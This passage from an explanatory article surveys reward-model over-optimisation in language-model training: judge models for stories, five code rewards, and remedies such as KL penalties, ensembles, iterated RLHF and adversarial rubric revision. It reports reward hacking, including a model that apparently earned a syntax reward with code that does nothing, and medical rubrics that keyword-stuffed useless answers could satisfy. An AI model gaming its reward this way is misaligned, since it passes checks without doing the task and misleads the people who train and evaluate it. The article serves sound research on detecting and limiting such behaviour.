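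The difference makes sense given how strongly each method optimises the score. Choosing from 16 outputs stays close to what the original model would write, while reinforcement learning can move the model much further, to outputs unlike any in the benchmark.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to everything the language model tends to write, however accurately it ranks them. Suppose a language model writes a poor, a fair and a good answer equally often, with qualities of 1, 2 and 3. One reward model ranks them perfectly, with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1, wrongly putting the fair answer first. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the second reward model initially improves average quality 50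 times as fast because it strongly discourages the poor answer. But it would eventually train the language model to write only fair answers.

A larger step size would fix this example, but it would not solve the problem when a reward model's scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others. The spread also depends on which model writes the answers. If a weak model's answers all get nearly the same low score, the weak model learns little, even if the same reward model works well for training a stronger model.

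Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judge models to compare stories, then used them to train story-writing models. Some judges reasoned before answering and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Training a judge for longer could also make it less effective for training writers, even when its accuracy rose. One reasoning judge produced a better writer at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training, at 82.3%.

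These results depend on the gold model, which is also a verdict-only judge and may share the winning side's tendencies. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only side's story in 42, close to an even split. High ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one set-up, the highest-rated version of the verdict-only side's writer began 94% of its stories with the same line.

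### Five rewards for code

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards for training models to program:

- **Format:** whether a program can extract any code from the output.
- **Syntax:** whether Python can parse the code.
- **Static checking:** the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely mistakes and poor style without running the code.
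- **Similarity:** how closely the tokens and the syntax tree match a reference solution.
- **Execution:** the share of tests passed.

The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems that each of four models solved after training on 1,438 hard problems. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes.

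| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 88.4 | 84.8 | 65.2 | 70.1 |
| Format | 88.4 | 84.1 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Syntax | 89.6 | 84.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| Similarity | 86.6 | 84.1 | 68.9 | 64.0 |
| Static checking | 85.4 | 85.4 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Execution | 91.5 | 84.8 | 59.1 | 68.3 |

The syntax reward caused the largest drop, from 65.2% to 49.4% for DiffuCoder. This reward gives full marks to any code that parses, even a program that does nothing. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that DiffuCoder learned to exploit this, though they did not examine its programs. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the same reward also lowered DiffuCoder's result when they trained it on easy or medium problems.

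Training DiffuCoder with the similarity reward, the one closest to an overlap metric, raised its HumanEval result but lowered its result on LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer problems, from 13.4% to 7.1%. Even the execution reward, the most direct measure of correctness, lowered its HumanEval result by six points.

Ouyang and colleagues recommend static checking as a faster alternative to running tests, which roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models. The evidence for this recommendation is mixed. Static checking clearly beat running tests on HumanEval for both diffusion models, but it made Qwen2.5-Coder worse than before training. Seed-Coder's scores all fall within two problems of each other, out of 164. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

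### Remedies

The most common remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. It kept the model from drifting as far, but quality at any given distance was no better than without it. A penalty can also be too strict. When Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths, the gold model rated stories from the weakest highest, with a peak of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. Those runs were fairly short, so ratings might have declined with more training. Training the model to imitate human text at the same time can also limit drift, and it restored readability in the ROUGE experiment.

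Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. In the best-of-n example, a developer could score each answer with three reward models and use the lowest score, so that a wrong answer would score well only if all three overrated it. But reward models trained on similar data may well share a mistake. In the title of a 2023 paper that Aouad and colleagues cite, Eisenstein and colleagues state that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

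Different kinds of reward can also complement each other. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with a check that the reference summary supports the generated one, and got higher ROUGE scores than with ROUGE as the only reward. But adding rewards together can also lower scores. DiffuCoder solved only 47.6% of HumanEval when trained with format and execution rewards combined, less than with either alone. Ouyang and colleagues reached 64.6% by introducing format, syntax, static checking and execution rewards in stages, compared with 57.3% when the same four were added together. The staged result was still slightly below the model's score before this training.

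Developers can also collect new preference labels as the model changes, and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula shows why this should help. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is βd ln k more than in a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances simply add up, and it cannot hold for very short rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds in a controlled setting and found that over-optimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next.

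For expert tasks, developers can look for loopholes before training starts. In Dai, Liu and colleagues' *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a language model wrote medical tasks with rubrics, then tried to satisfy each rubric with as useless an answer as possible. If an honest answer didn't score at least 0.20 higher than the useless one, the rubric counted as exploitable and the model revised it up to twice. Nearly 99% of the rubrics were exploitable by this strict standard. A typical weakness was a criterion such as "mentions that…", which a keyword alone could satisfy.

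On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 10.9 points higher than one trained on unrevised rubrics. Most of that gain came from continually improving the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics, while the search for loopholes added 2.7 points.

Dai and colleagues didn't train on the physicians' rubrics or use them to choose which version of the model to report. Gehrmann argues for this separation in general, because a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. In the ROUGE experiment, judging by ROUGE alone would have favoured the least readable summaries.

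The separate measure also has to be good. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) trained translation systems on the learned metric BLEURT. For Japanese to English, the BLEU score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. A developer using BLEU as the independent check would have rejected that system. But human raters who compared translations for three language pairs found that the systems trained on BLEURT left out less of the original meaning.
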